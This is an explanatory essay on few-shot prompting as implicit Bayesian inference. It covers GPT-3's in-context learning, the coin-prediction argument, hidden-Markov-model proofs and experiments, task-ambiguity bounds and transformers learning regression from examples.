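# Few-shot prompting as meta-learning: how a language model infers the task, the writer and the format behind a prompt

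## What few-shot prompting is, and the claim that it is inference

Few-shot prompting means getting a language model to do a task by showing it a few completed examples. A language model is a program that takes some text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous collection of writing and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

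A model with only this training is a base model. The assistants that most people use are post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions and answer questions. A base model predicts the next token of a text and has no built-in notion of a user who wants something.

Here is a short few-shot prompt:

```
17 + 26 = 43
48 + 35 = 83
59 + 24 =
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, which are examples with an input and an output. The third is the new question, and a capable model continues it with 83. The prompt writer can also include working in the demonstrations ("7 and 6 make 13, write 3 and carry 1"), and the model will then usually write out some working before its own answer. Such working is called a chain of thought, whether it appears in a demonstration or in the model's output. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement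 from the demonstrations comes only from the text of the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The prompt contains no instruction to add and no statement that the sums are correct. A human reader fills in both without noticing, and the dispute is over what a language model fills in.

### In-context learning in the GPT-3 paper

The standard description of few-shot prompting comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a task. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and varied the number of demonstrations in the prompt. "Zero-shot" meant an instruction and no demonstrations, "one-shot" meant one demonstration, and "few-shot"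 meant as many as the model could take in at once, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

Those numbers are now out of date, though the description has held up better. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues noted in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) that a task description alone sometimes does nearly as well as demonstrations, and that other researchers were putting so many demonstrations in their prompts that "few" no longer fitted.

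Brown and colleagues call the whole process meta-learning, a general term for training on many tasks so that a new one needs little data. In the outer loop, training slowly changes the weights, and the model acquires a broad set of skills and the ability to spot patterns. In the inner loop, which they call in-context learning, the model uses these abilities while processing a single prompt to adapt to the task or recognise it. Training on ordinary text can produce this inner loop because documents repeat themselves. A page of sums or a phrase book repeats the same small task, and a model that picks up the task by the second line will predict the tenth line better.

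The inner loop need not resemble the outer one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that the inner procedure runs in the network's activations, the temporary values computed while processing a text, and may have a different learning rate and different built-in preferences from the algorithm that set the weights. So we can't infer what the model does with a prompt just from knowing that it was trained by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights.

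### The claim that the model infers a writer

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, makes a more specific claim about that inner procedure. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes neural networks as becoming more Bayesian as problems get harder, and he has applied the same idea to prompts. The text that a GPT model trains on comes from all sorts of people, and each passage is a slightly different prediction problem depending on who is writing, how competent they are and how well they spell. Such properties are latent variables, which are unstated but affect every later token. Training a model to predict well therefore pushes it to infer them from whatever text it has so far. The model treats a few-shot prompt the same way as any other text.

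The claim that few-shot prompting is inference was meant to explain why demonstrations can help even when their answers are wrong. Some chain-of-thought demonstrations with garbled arithmetic had outperformed carefully written prompts, and prompts with shuffled answers had done better than prompts with no demonstrations. Gwern argues that a wrong answer still helps narrow down the range of plausible numbers, the length and layout of an answer, and what the person asking seems to expect. Similarly, somebody's wrong answer can help a person understand a baffling exam question. Gwern thinks it makes little sense to call a prompt right or wrong, because a prompt is more like a program, whose effect depends on the machine that runs it.

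He hedges the claim once, noting that a bad prompt may also help a particular model by accident. He is thinking mainly of base models, and he expects training on human feedback, a common form of post-training, to make the link between prompt and behaviour harder to interpret.

People seem to do this too. A person given two wrong sums and no explanation will also start wondering who wrote them. This doesn't weaken the claim that few-shot prompting is inference. It only counts against another view Gwern holds, that a model's way of using a prompt must be alien to us.

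### Why prediction rewards inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why to expect such inference from any predictor with a memory, not just a language model, and its simplest example is a coin.

Suppose somebody draws a coin from a bag that holds coins of every possible bias and tosses it ten times. Before each toss, a predictor gives a probability for heads. After the toss, it receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so confident mistakes get large penalties. The process then repeats with a new coin, and the predictor never learns any coin's bias. Which strategy gives the lowest average penalty?

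Write θ for the hidden bias, τ for a whole sequence of tosses, and π(τ) for the probability that the predictor gives to that sequence. The average penalty is

−Σ P(τ) log π(τ), with P(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ),

where the first sum runs over sequences and the second over biases. This quantity is smallest when π equals P. So the best predictor reproduces the mixture of all the coins in the bag, each weighted by how common it is. A predictor that matches the mixture over whole sequences must also match it toss by toss, and that forces it to shift weight, after each toss, towards the biases that made the toss likely. Nobody programs this in. It is what the cheapest strategy amounts to.

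For the coin, the best probability for heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). After three heads and one tail, in any order, that gives 4/6. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain everything in the history that bears on the next toss. They exist only in the predictor, since the coin keeps no record of its tosses. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network (20 memory cells, sequences of ten tosses) on this game and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice that closely resembled the theoretical one, with heads-then-tails in nearly the same place as tails-then-heads.

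Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) followed this up on a wider set of prediction and gambling tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Their trained networks behaved like the ideal Bayesian solutions. The two systems' internal computations were also similar, in that each system could approximately simulate the other's.

Gwern suggests that a prompt reduces in the same way, but to a far longer list. The entries might include that the writer is an English speaker, American, telling the truth and of above-average intelligence, and that the text is a short piece in Markdown with one typo so far. The list can omit the exact misspelling, just as the coin's list omits the order of the tosses, but it must include the fact that the writer misspells things, because that affects the next sentence. Nobody can derive a language model's list by hand, as one can for a coin, although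 researchers have found signs of a few entries.

The coin derivation assumes that the predictor has reached the minimum of its penalty and that the true source is among its hypotheses. Ortega and colleagues warn that on inputs unlike the training data, such as longer sequences, the predictor's behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise. A bare list of wrong sums is a fairly odd document, so a model could come close to the minimum on the web as a whole and still handle that list badly. The argument therefore gives a good reason to look for inference in language models, but experiments have to establish whether it is there.

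### Two wrong sums

The calculation behind all this is Bayes' rule. Let θ be a hypothesis about where a text comes from and x the text so far. Then

P(θ | x) = P(θ) × P(x | θ) / P(x).

P(θ) is the prior, the belief before the evidence. P(x | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(θ | x) is the posterior, the belief after the evidence, and P(x) is whatever number makes the posteriors add up to one. To predict what comes next, a Bayesian does not pick the best hypothesis and forget the others. The prediction averages over all of them:

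P(next | x) = Σ P(θ | x) × P(next | θ, x).

This is the posterior predictive distribution, and it depends on the prior as well as the examples. Ortega and colleagues ask for the next number after 1, 2, 3, 4 and point out that 29 is a legitimate answer, since a fourth-degree polynomial runs through all five values. Examples alone never rule out such alternatives. People say 5 because, before seeing the examples, they already consider counting far more likely than that polynomial.

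Now take the earlier prompt and change the answers:

```
17 + 26 = 33
48 + 35 = 73
59 + 24 =
```

Both answers are wrong by ten, and in both cases the mistake is a forgotten carry. Suppose there are only two kinds of writer. A careful one has a prior of 0.95 and gives the carry-less answer to a sum like these with probability 0.02. The other kind drops carries. It has a prior of 0.05 and gives that answer with probability 0.9. (The numbers are made up, and the example assumes that a given writer's slips are independent of one another.)

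After the first line, the carry-dropper's share is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the careful writer's is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The posterior for the carry-dropper is 0.045 / 0.064, or about 0.70. Multiplying the shares by 0.9 and 0.02 again for the second line raises the posterior to 0.99.

| Demonstrations read | Posterior for the carry-dropper | Probability of 73 for 59 + 24 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.06 |
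| one | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| two | 0.99 | 0.89 |

So a good predictor should continue with 73. Even if it would write the correct sum, 83, after other prompts, it can still give 73 most of its probability here, because it was trained to predict what comes next in the text it is given.

Two lines are enough because each one multiplies the odds by 45. More generally, if a predictor averages over hypotheses, its total log loss on a text of any length is at most −log P(θ) higher than if it had known the right hypothesis, θ, from the start. With a prior of 0.05, that limit is about 4.3 bits, and the predictor incurs nearly all of this extra loss on the two sums. A lower prior slows the inference. If only one writer in a thousand drops carries, the posterior after two sums is 0.67.

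The effect of wrong demonstrations depends on the kind of mistake they contain. Suppose the lines had been 17 + 26 = 91 and 48 + 35 = 12, which dropping carries does not explain. Let the second kind of writer now be a guesser, again with a prior of 0.05, who writes any of the 90 two-digit numbers at random, and let the careful writer's rare slips be spread evenly over the wrong ones. Two such lines make the guesser more than 99% probable. But a guesser gives each number only about 1.1%, while almost all the probability left for the careful writer goes to the correct sum, raising its total to about 1.9%. Software that always takes the most probable answer would still print 83. The same rule therefore implies that systematic errors should get copied, while random ones may do little damage.

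This flexibility is also the account's weakness, because anyone free to choose the priors and hypotheses can make it fit almost any result after seeing it. Results support the account only when the hypotheses were fixed in advance, or when it predicts an effect that rival accounts do not.

### The literal reading, task learning and pattern copying

On the literal reading, a model follows the prompt's instruction, treats the demonstrations as correct examples of what is wanted, and imitates any reasoning they include. Nearly everybody writes prompts on this assumption, with good reason. Brown and colleagues had in mind the way a person picks up a task from a brief instruction or a couple of examples, and prompts written that way do work. Post-training strengthens the case, since much of it rewards a model for following instructions. The literal reading is harder to defend when prompts contain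 mistakes. If the demonstrations specify the task, bad ones should do harm roughly in proportion to how bad they are.

On the view that in-context learning is task learning, the demonstrations are training data from which the model gets an input-output rule that it did not have before. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, propose that the model computes something like weight updates from the demonstrations and applies them to itself for the length of the prompt, a sort of implicit fine-tuning. They compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning on real tasks and found that the two behave alike in several respects, though this doesn't show that they share a mechanism. The view is also supported by GPT-3's ability to use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition, since the model is unlikely to have known the word already. Somebody who holds this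 view would expect the model to pick up "add the columns, ignore the carry" from the two wrong sums, without any notion of a writer.

Pattern copying is the rival explanation that assumes the least, since it needs neither a writer nor a new rule. Text is full of parallel constructions, and a model that continues them will often predict the next words correctly. Lampinen and colleagues see few-shot prompts as a special case of this. After "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci", the line "goodbye->" calls for a word related to "goodbye" as the French was to the English in the earlier pairs. This view explains why layout should matter so much. But the model in this example carries over a relation, as in the puzzle "Paris is to France as London is to what?", and no string in the prompt contains the answer. If "pattern" covers relations that abstract, there is no sharp line between copying and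 inference.

The wrong sums don't settle which view is right, because a model would answer 73 whether it had inferred a careless writer, learned to add without carrying, or merely repeated the previous answer, which is also 73. A better test is whether other kinds of error become more likely. If the model has inferred a pupil who is weak at arithmetic, it should also be more likely to get a subtraction such as 52 − 17 wrong, and perhaps to misspell a word in the next word problem. Learning only a rule about addition would not have these effects. The views are not strictly exclusive, since a network could approximate a posterior through something like an implicit weight update.

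### What "meta-learning" means

Part of the disagreement is over the term "meta-learning". In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) offer an alternative, arguing that few-shot examples often locate a task the model has already learned. Their evidence is a French-to-English translation test. A few sentence pairs cannot teach a model French, so the knowledge must already be in the weights, and a good enough cue should bring it out without examples. On a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a bare prompt with the names of the two languages and colons scored 33.3, while ten demonstrations in the style of the original GPT-3 paper scored 27.9. Adding one demonstration to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. A prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator" scored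 32.9 without examples.

The result is suggestive but rather small. It covers only one task, because of a limited budget. On the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the bare prompt scored lower than the ten demonstrations, 23.5 to 25.1, and OpenAI's 64-shot score on the larger model, 38.3, was higher than anything Reynolds and McDonell achieved. Still, the result shows that a few well-chosen words can sometimes replace demonstrations, which would be surprising if demonstrations worked by teaching the model. Xie and colleagues, who proved for synthetic documents that a next-token predictor can do this sort of inference, also describe in-context learning as locating something already learned.

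In a footnote to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues say that "meta-learning" covers both learning a new task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training, and that it refers only to the structure of an inner and an outer loop. Gwern uses the word in the same inclusive way. A finding that wrong answers in the examples do little harm therefore counts against meta-learning if the term means that the prompt teaches something new, but is unsurprising if it means that training has produced a model that infers latent variables well. Lampinen and colleagues use the term more broadly still, for any training in which earlier context helps with later predictions, so working out what a pronoun refers to is a minor case of it. The names of the loops also vary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pretrained model the inner loop and has the examples in the prompt guide the outer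 one.

Two narrower terms avoid most of this. Task recognition means using demonstrations to identify a task the model already learned in training. Task learning means using them to acquire an input-output rule the model did not have. Bayes' rule can describe both, and the boundary between them is less sharp than the terms suggest. For example, a predictor trained on thousands of coins from a bag may never have been trained on one that lands heads exactly 37% of the time. Given enough tosses of such a coin, its estimate will still settle on 37%. We can describe this as recognising a coin from the bag or as learning about a new one.

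## Documents generated by hidden Markov models: inference that can be proved

The coin argument ignores that words depend on the words before them and that a few-shot prompt is usually unlike the documents in the training data. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) addressed both in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They defined an artificial kind of document simple enough to analyse and proved that an ideal next-token predictor for such documents would infer the task behind a few-shot prompt. They then trained small networks on these documents to see whether real predictors do the same.

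### Hidden states and concepts

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of tokens from a chain of hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it, according to a table of transition probabilities, and produces a visible token. A reader sees only the tokens and has to guess the states from them.

In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, a hidden state has two parts, an entity and a property. If the entity is Albert Einstein, the token is "German" when the property is nationality and "physicist" when it is occupation. The entity tends to stay the same for a while, but the property changes quickly. A short biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, and another kind of document would go through the properties in a different order.

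Xie and colleagues call the table of transition probabilities a concept. To make a document, the generator draws a concept from a prior and uses it to run the chain to the end, so the concept is a latent variable of the whole document. In real text, a concept would have to cover much more. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a "news topics" concept, which includes the vocabulary of news, the way people write articles, and the relation between an article and its topic.

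Here is a few-shot prompt for the biography concept:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Each line on its own is ordinary biographical text. But after "German" a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation, and this prompt jumps to Mahatma Gandhi, which is very unlikely in a biography of Einstein. A prompt with many demonstrations contains many such jumps, so the whole prompt is improbable even under the right concept. The standard theorem that posteriors converge to the truth doesn't cover this case, because it typically assumes independent observations or data from the same distribution as the model. Xie and colleagues had to show that the inference still works despite the jumps.

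### Why the true concept wins

Write S for the prompt (the demonstrations and the new question), n for the number of demonstrations, y for a possible answer, and θ* for the concept that produced the demonstrations. The posterior predictive distribution is then an average over concepts:

P(y | S) = Σ P(y | S, θ) × P(θ | S).

By Bayes' rule, P(θ | S) is proportional to P(θ) × P(S | θ). Only the relative sizes of these weights matter, so we can divide all of them by the same number, P(S | θ*). The weight of a concept θ becomes

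P(θ) × P(S | θ) / P(S | θ*) = P(θ) × exp(n × r(θ)),

where r(θ) = (1/n) × log [P(S | θ) / P(S | θ*)].

This rewriting is useful because r(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. For the true concept θ*, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the weight stays at P(θ*) however long the prompt gets. For any other concept, if r(θ) settles at a negative number, the weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the limit, only θ* has any weight left, and the average over concepts becomes the prediction of θ*.

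So everything depends on whether r(θ) is negative for every rival. If the demonstrations were independent under each concept, this would be easy, because on average the true source gives its own output a higher probability than a rival does. In a hidden Markov model, though, the state carries over from one demonstration to the next. The proof gets round this with the delimiter, the token between demonstrations (a newline in the example above). A delimiter reveals that the chain is in one of a few special states, which limits how much can carry over, and Xie and colleagues show that treating the demonstrations as separate then costs at most a constant amount for each one. Their limit on r(θ) for long prompts is

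r(θ) < −(KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ) + ε_start + ε_delim.

Here k is the number of tokens in a demonstration. KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at token j, the average logarithm of how much more probable the source of the prompt makes that token than θ does. The two ε terms account for the mismatch between prompts and documents, one for the way a demonstration begins and one for the delimiter. If the KL terms add up to more than the two ε terms combined for every rival concept θ, then r(θ) is always negative. Xie and colleagues call this the distinguishability condition. When it holds, along with some technical assumptions, the predictor's top answer converges on the best possible one as n grows.

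Suppose, for illustration, that each demonstration gives 1.2 nats of evidence for the true concept over a rival, and the mismatch subtracts 0.5 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The net gain is 0.7 nats per demonstration, or 7 nats after ten. Since e⁷ is about 1,100, the odds would then be 1,100 to 1 in favour of the true concept if the two started out equally likely. With four such rivals, all as likely as the true concept at the start, the posterior for the true concept would be 99.6%. If a rival began with a prior 1,000 times as high, ten demonstrations would bring the two about level, and twenty would put the odds at 1,200 to 1 in favour of the true concept.

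By comparison, each wrong sum in the dropped-carry example provided 3.8 nats of evidence, with no loss from mismatch. If a demonstration provides only 0.4 nats and the mismatch still subtracts 0.5, the theorem gives no guarantee, however long the prompt is.

A very improbable jump has little effect on the inference if it is about equally improbable under every concept, because only the ratios between these probabilities enter the calculation. If the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" has a probability of one in a thousand under every concept, it cancels out completely. It lowers the true concept's log-likelihood by 0.5 nats relative to another concept only if the jump is more likely under that other concept, say one in 600 against one in 1,000.

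### Evidence in the inputs

The sum in the condition runs over all k tokens of a demonstration, and only the last of these is the answer. "Albert Einstein was" already looks more like a biography than a recipe before "German" appears. Longer demonstrations therefore help even if the extra tokens have no direct bearing on the answer. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, an input without its label provides little evidence about which rule to apply. Evidence from the inputs could also help explain why wrong labels might do limited damage, though the theorem assumes that the demonstrations come from θ*.

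Xie and colleagues also treat the case in which some rival concepts are too similar to the true concept for the condition to hold. These rivals make similar predictions, so mistaking one for the true concept does less harm. Under further assumptions, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each demonstration.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested the prediction that longer demonstrations improve accuracy, using GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. The test passages were 200 to 300 characters long. Five demonstrations of the same length gave 69.8% accuracy, and five of about twice the length gave 70.7%, despite being less like the test passages. Repeating the five short demonstrations to fill the space gave 69.6%, so the improvement did not come from the longer prompt alone. Ten different short demonstrations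 gave 71.4%. These results fit the theory, but a gain of less than one point from longer demonstrations on one task is weak evidence.

### Testing it on artificial documents

To test their theory, Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC, which has five concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. The documents look like gibberish because the vocabulary consists of 50, 100 or 150 arbitrary letter strings. Each prompt contains between 0 and 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. The correct answer is always the most probable token under the true concept.

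They trained two kinds of network, Transformers and LSTMs. A Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, lets each position in a text draw directly on all earlier ones, while an LSTM, an older design, reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. In both, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy with 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs.

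| Model | Weights | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier, even though a guess is less likely to be right when there are more tokens to choose from. The model has to infer the current hidden state as well as the concept, and with a larger vocabulary each token provides more information about the state that produced it.

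At vocabulary size 50, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted ordinary documents equally well, with a loss of 1.33 on held-out text, but the 16-layer model was more accurate on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that size helps in-context learning beyond its effect on prediction. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because the error ranges of the two accuracies overlap. The LSTM is stronger evidence that a model can be better at in-context learning without being better at prediction, because its loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, but its accuracy was 11 points higher. Prompts differ from typical documents, so two networks that agree on typical documents can still treat prompts differently, as Ortega and colleagues had warned about unfamiliar inputs in general.

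Whether LSTMs or transformers do better at this probably depends on details of training and of the data. When *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) repeated the comparison on GINC with three-token demonstrations, the transformer did better. With 64 demonstrations it reached 65.1%, while the LSTM reached only 37.7%, less than the 42.6% the LSTM scored with none.

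Xie and colleagues also tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set, and GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. An ideal predictor might show a little of this sensitivity, because reordering the demonstrations changes the jumps between them, but differences this large look more like a fault of the network than a result of inference.

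The other odd result was that a few demonstrations were sometimes worse than none. This happened when Xie and colleagues made the transitions more nearly deterministic and raised the number of concepts to 12. Accuracy dropped with the first demonstrations and could recover as more were added. They suspect that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt interferes with the model's predictions at first. That fits the theory, in which the mismatch between prompts and training text makes the concept harder to infer. The drop also resembles GPT-3's result on the French translation test, where adding one demonstration to a bare prompt lowered the score.

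### Taking away the concepts

The most useful experiments on GINC are those in which in-context learning fails, because researchers can change GINC's training data at will, which they can't do with the web. Xie and colleagues ran three such experiments on the 4-layer transformer with the 50-token vocabulary.

When all the training documents came from one concept, extra demonstrations no longer raised accuracy. A model trained on a single concept never has to infer which concept a document comes from, so training does not teach it to do so. In-context learning also failed when the training data had random transitions, which included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. This suggests that variety alone is not enough and that the documents also need an unstated property that stays fixed from beginning to end.

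In the third experiment, the training data were normal, but the prompts came from five concepts the data did not include. The model did not learn the new concepts from the demonstrations. This is expected under Bayes' rule, since a concept with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) found the same failure in a different type of sequence model, so it isn't limited to transformers or LSTMs.

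On GINC, in-context learning is task recognition, but it is less clear whether that holds elsewhere. GINC has only five concepts, and regression experiments with many more training tasks have produced something closer to task learning. The Stanford AI Lab post also mentions a made-up task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports. GPT-3 handled it almost perfectly, although the training data is unlikely to have contained it. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that a concept may consist of parts, so a model could combine a known operation such as relabelling with familiar categories. But that makes it much harder to define which tasks are absent from training, and so to predict when a model should fail.

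### What the proof assumes

Like the coin argument, the theorem assumes that the language model fits the training data perfectly and that the true source (here θ*) has a non-zero prior. The proof uses nothing else about the language model, so the result is a fact about conditional probability in a family of hidden Markov models. It shows what perfect prediction would look like, but not whether GPT-3 or any later model comes close.

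The experiments narrow this gap for small networks on data that suit the theory. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, point out that research on this kind of recognition has relied on synthetic data or on pure theory. The proof also does not explain the mechanism, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) observes that the work with hidden Markov models did not uncover how a transformer learns to infer the weights of the different hypotheses. Good prediction also does not imply that the model could state the concept if asked, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) treats answering the next question and recovering the rule as separate abilities.

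The condition is very conservative. GINC has 100 hidden states, so the least likely opening state has a probability of at most 1/100. This alone makes ε_start at least 4.6 nats, far above the 0.5 in the worked example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so inference can still succeed when the condition fails, and one can't determine whether inference will succeed on a real prompt by adding up the terms.

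GINC also contains no writers who make mistakes. Every demonstration is a faithful sample from its concept, and the concepts differ only in how properties follow one another. To apply the result to careless writers or false answers, we have to assume that the training data contain enough such writers for the model to have learned them as concepts. That is plausible for the web, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

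### Task ambiguity

In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption of a perfect fit and replace it with an explicit limit on the error remaining after training. They also study the effect of a finite number of demonstrations, whereas Xie and colleagues let the number go to infinity.

Their main quantity is task ambiguity. The words "Albert Einstein was" could lead to "German", "a physicist" or "wise", depending on the task. For a prompt x, let θₓ be the most probable task. The ambiguity is

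A(x) = 1 − P(θₓ | x),

the share of the posterior that belongs to all the other tasks. If the likeliest task has a posterior of 0.4, the ambiguity is 0.6. Without demonstrations, the limit on the model's error is the training error plus A(x). With m demonstrations, the ambiguity part of the limit becomes

(b × c × ε)ᵐ × A(x),

and a small extra term allows for text that carries over from one demonstration to the next. In this formula c is the largest ratio between the priors of any two tasks, and b, which is at least 1, also reflects the carry-over. The quantity ε gets smaller as the individual demonstrations get clearer. It is the largest value of A/(1 − A) among the demonstrations, divided by 1 − A(x).

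If each demonstration has an ambiguity of 0.1 on its own, ε is about 0.28. If no task has more than twice the prior of another and b is 1, each demonstration multiplies the term by 0.56, and five of them reduce it from the ambiguity of 0.6 to 0.03. If some task has four times the prior of another, the factor is 1.11 and the limit gets worse with every demonstration. This threshold, a factor of 1, is the main improvement on earlier theory. Jiao and colleagues note that one previous analysis implied that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity, which doesn't match what people observe, and they attribute the mismatch to its neglect of unequal priors.

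*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) deals with ambiguity that never goes away. If users write the same prompt for different tasks, a model can't tell from the prompt which task is meant, and some error remains however good the model is.

The theory of Jiao and colleagues replaces an assumption that no real model meets, but it has heavy requirements of its own. It assumes that every demonstration, taken alone, already points to the task that the bare question makes most likely. Read strictly, this excludes prompts whose demonstrations overturn the obvious reading of the question, which is one of the main reasons to write demonstrations at all. The theory's limit on training error also requires a transformer with a single block whose width grows exponentially with the length of the text. Even for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and a text of ten,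 the width is on the order of 10¹⁸, far larger than in any real model.

The argument extends to chains of thought if a task is treated as a sequence of smaller tasks, such as a multiplication followed by a subtraction. If any two candidate sequences differ in more than K steps, the exponent m rises to m × K. The steps shown in a demonstration then provide additional evidence about which operations to perform and in what order, and the model can follow a sequence that never occurred as a whole in training. But the limit on the error now includes the difference between the priors in training and in reasoning, multiplied by at least one over the probability of the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 1/10 each, that multiplier is 10¹⁰⁰. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative unless the two priors are almost identical. The idea that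 reasoning steps help to identify the task therefore remains a hypothesis for real prompts.

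## Lines fitted from examples: choosing a known task or learning a new one

The networks trained on GINC could choose among the five concepts in their training data, but they could not learn a new one. Five concepts are too few to show whether a network trained on thousands of tasks could. Linear regression, the fitting of a linear function to data points, suits this question better because researchers can set the number of training tasks anywhere up to about a million and compute the ideal answer to every prompt.

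### A network that has only ever seen regression

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence came from one linear function,

y = w · x,

where x is a list of 20 input numbers and w is a list of 20 coefficients that the network never sees. For every sequence they drew a new w and new inputs from a normal distribution and wrote out the pairs x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The network had to predict each y from the pairs before it. Each sequence is therefore a few-shot prompt in which the pairs are the demonstrations and w is the latent variable.

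The network had 9.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million functions. On new functions, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The standard method, least squares, finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. With no noise, it recovers the function exactly from 20 examples, so the network was slightly worse than the best possible method.

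Memorizing the training functions can't explain this result. If the network had used whichever of its 32 million training functions was closest to the new one, its error would have been about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct functions. It did about as well on new functions as the first network, although using the closest of those 10,000 would have given an error of about 0.5.

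The network did similarly well on other kinds of function, including small decision trees, where it outperformed standard tree-fitting methods when given 100 examples. These results show that a transformer can learn a new input-output rule from a prompt, but not that a language model does so, because this network was trained only to do this.

### Two ideal answers to the same examples

The ideal answer depends on which functions could have produced the examples. Suppose y = wx plus random noise with variance σ² = 1, where the input x and the slope w are single numbers, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 2.5.

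Suppose first that training only ever used two slopes, 1 and 3, equally often. The likelihood of the example is proportional to exp(−(2.5 − w)²/2), which is 0.325 for slope 1 and 0.882 for slope 3. The posterior for slope 3 is therefore 0.882 / (0.325 + 0.882), or 0.73, and the best estimate is the weighted average

0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.46.

The same method works for a longer list of equally common tasks. Each slope w on the list gets a weight proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wxⱼ)²/2σ²), where the sum runs over the examples. The estimate is the weighted average of the slopes.

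Now suppose that training drew a fresh slope every time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ² = 1. The average then runs over every possible slope, and it works out to

ŵ = Σxⱼyⱼ / (Σxⱼ² + σ²/τ²).

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with an extra term in the denominator that pulls the estimate towards zero, the centre of the prior. For the single example, it gives 2.5 / (1 + 1) = 1.25.

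Both answers are Bayesian, and each is correct under its own prior. More examples do not always make them converge. The table shows what happens if we add examples at x = 1 whose y values average 2.5.

| Examples | Estimate from the list {1, 3} | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.48 |

If the true slope is 2.5, ridge regression approaches it slowly, while the predictor with the list puts nearly all its probability on a wrong slope. Training a network on a finite list of tasks and testing it on a task outside the list can therefore show which of the two it resembles.

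### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with functions with eight coefficients, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew a fixed list of tasks from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on that list alone, and repeated the experiment with lists of different lengths. Every training run used new inputs and noise, so only the tasks recurred.

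When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the predictor that has the list of training tasks. It was close to optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it behaved less like that predictor and more like ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than a predictor limited to the list could.

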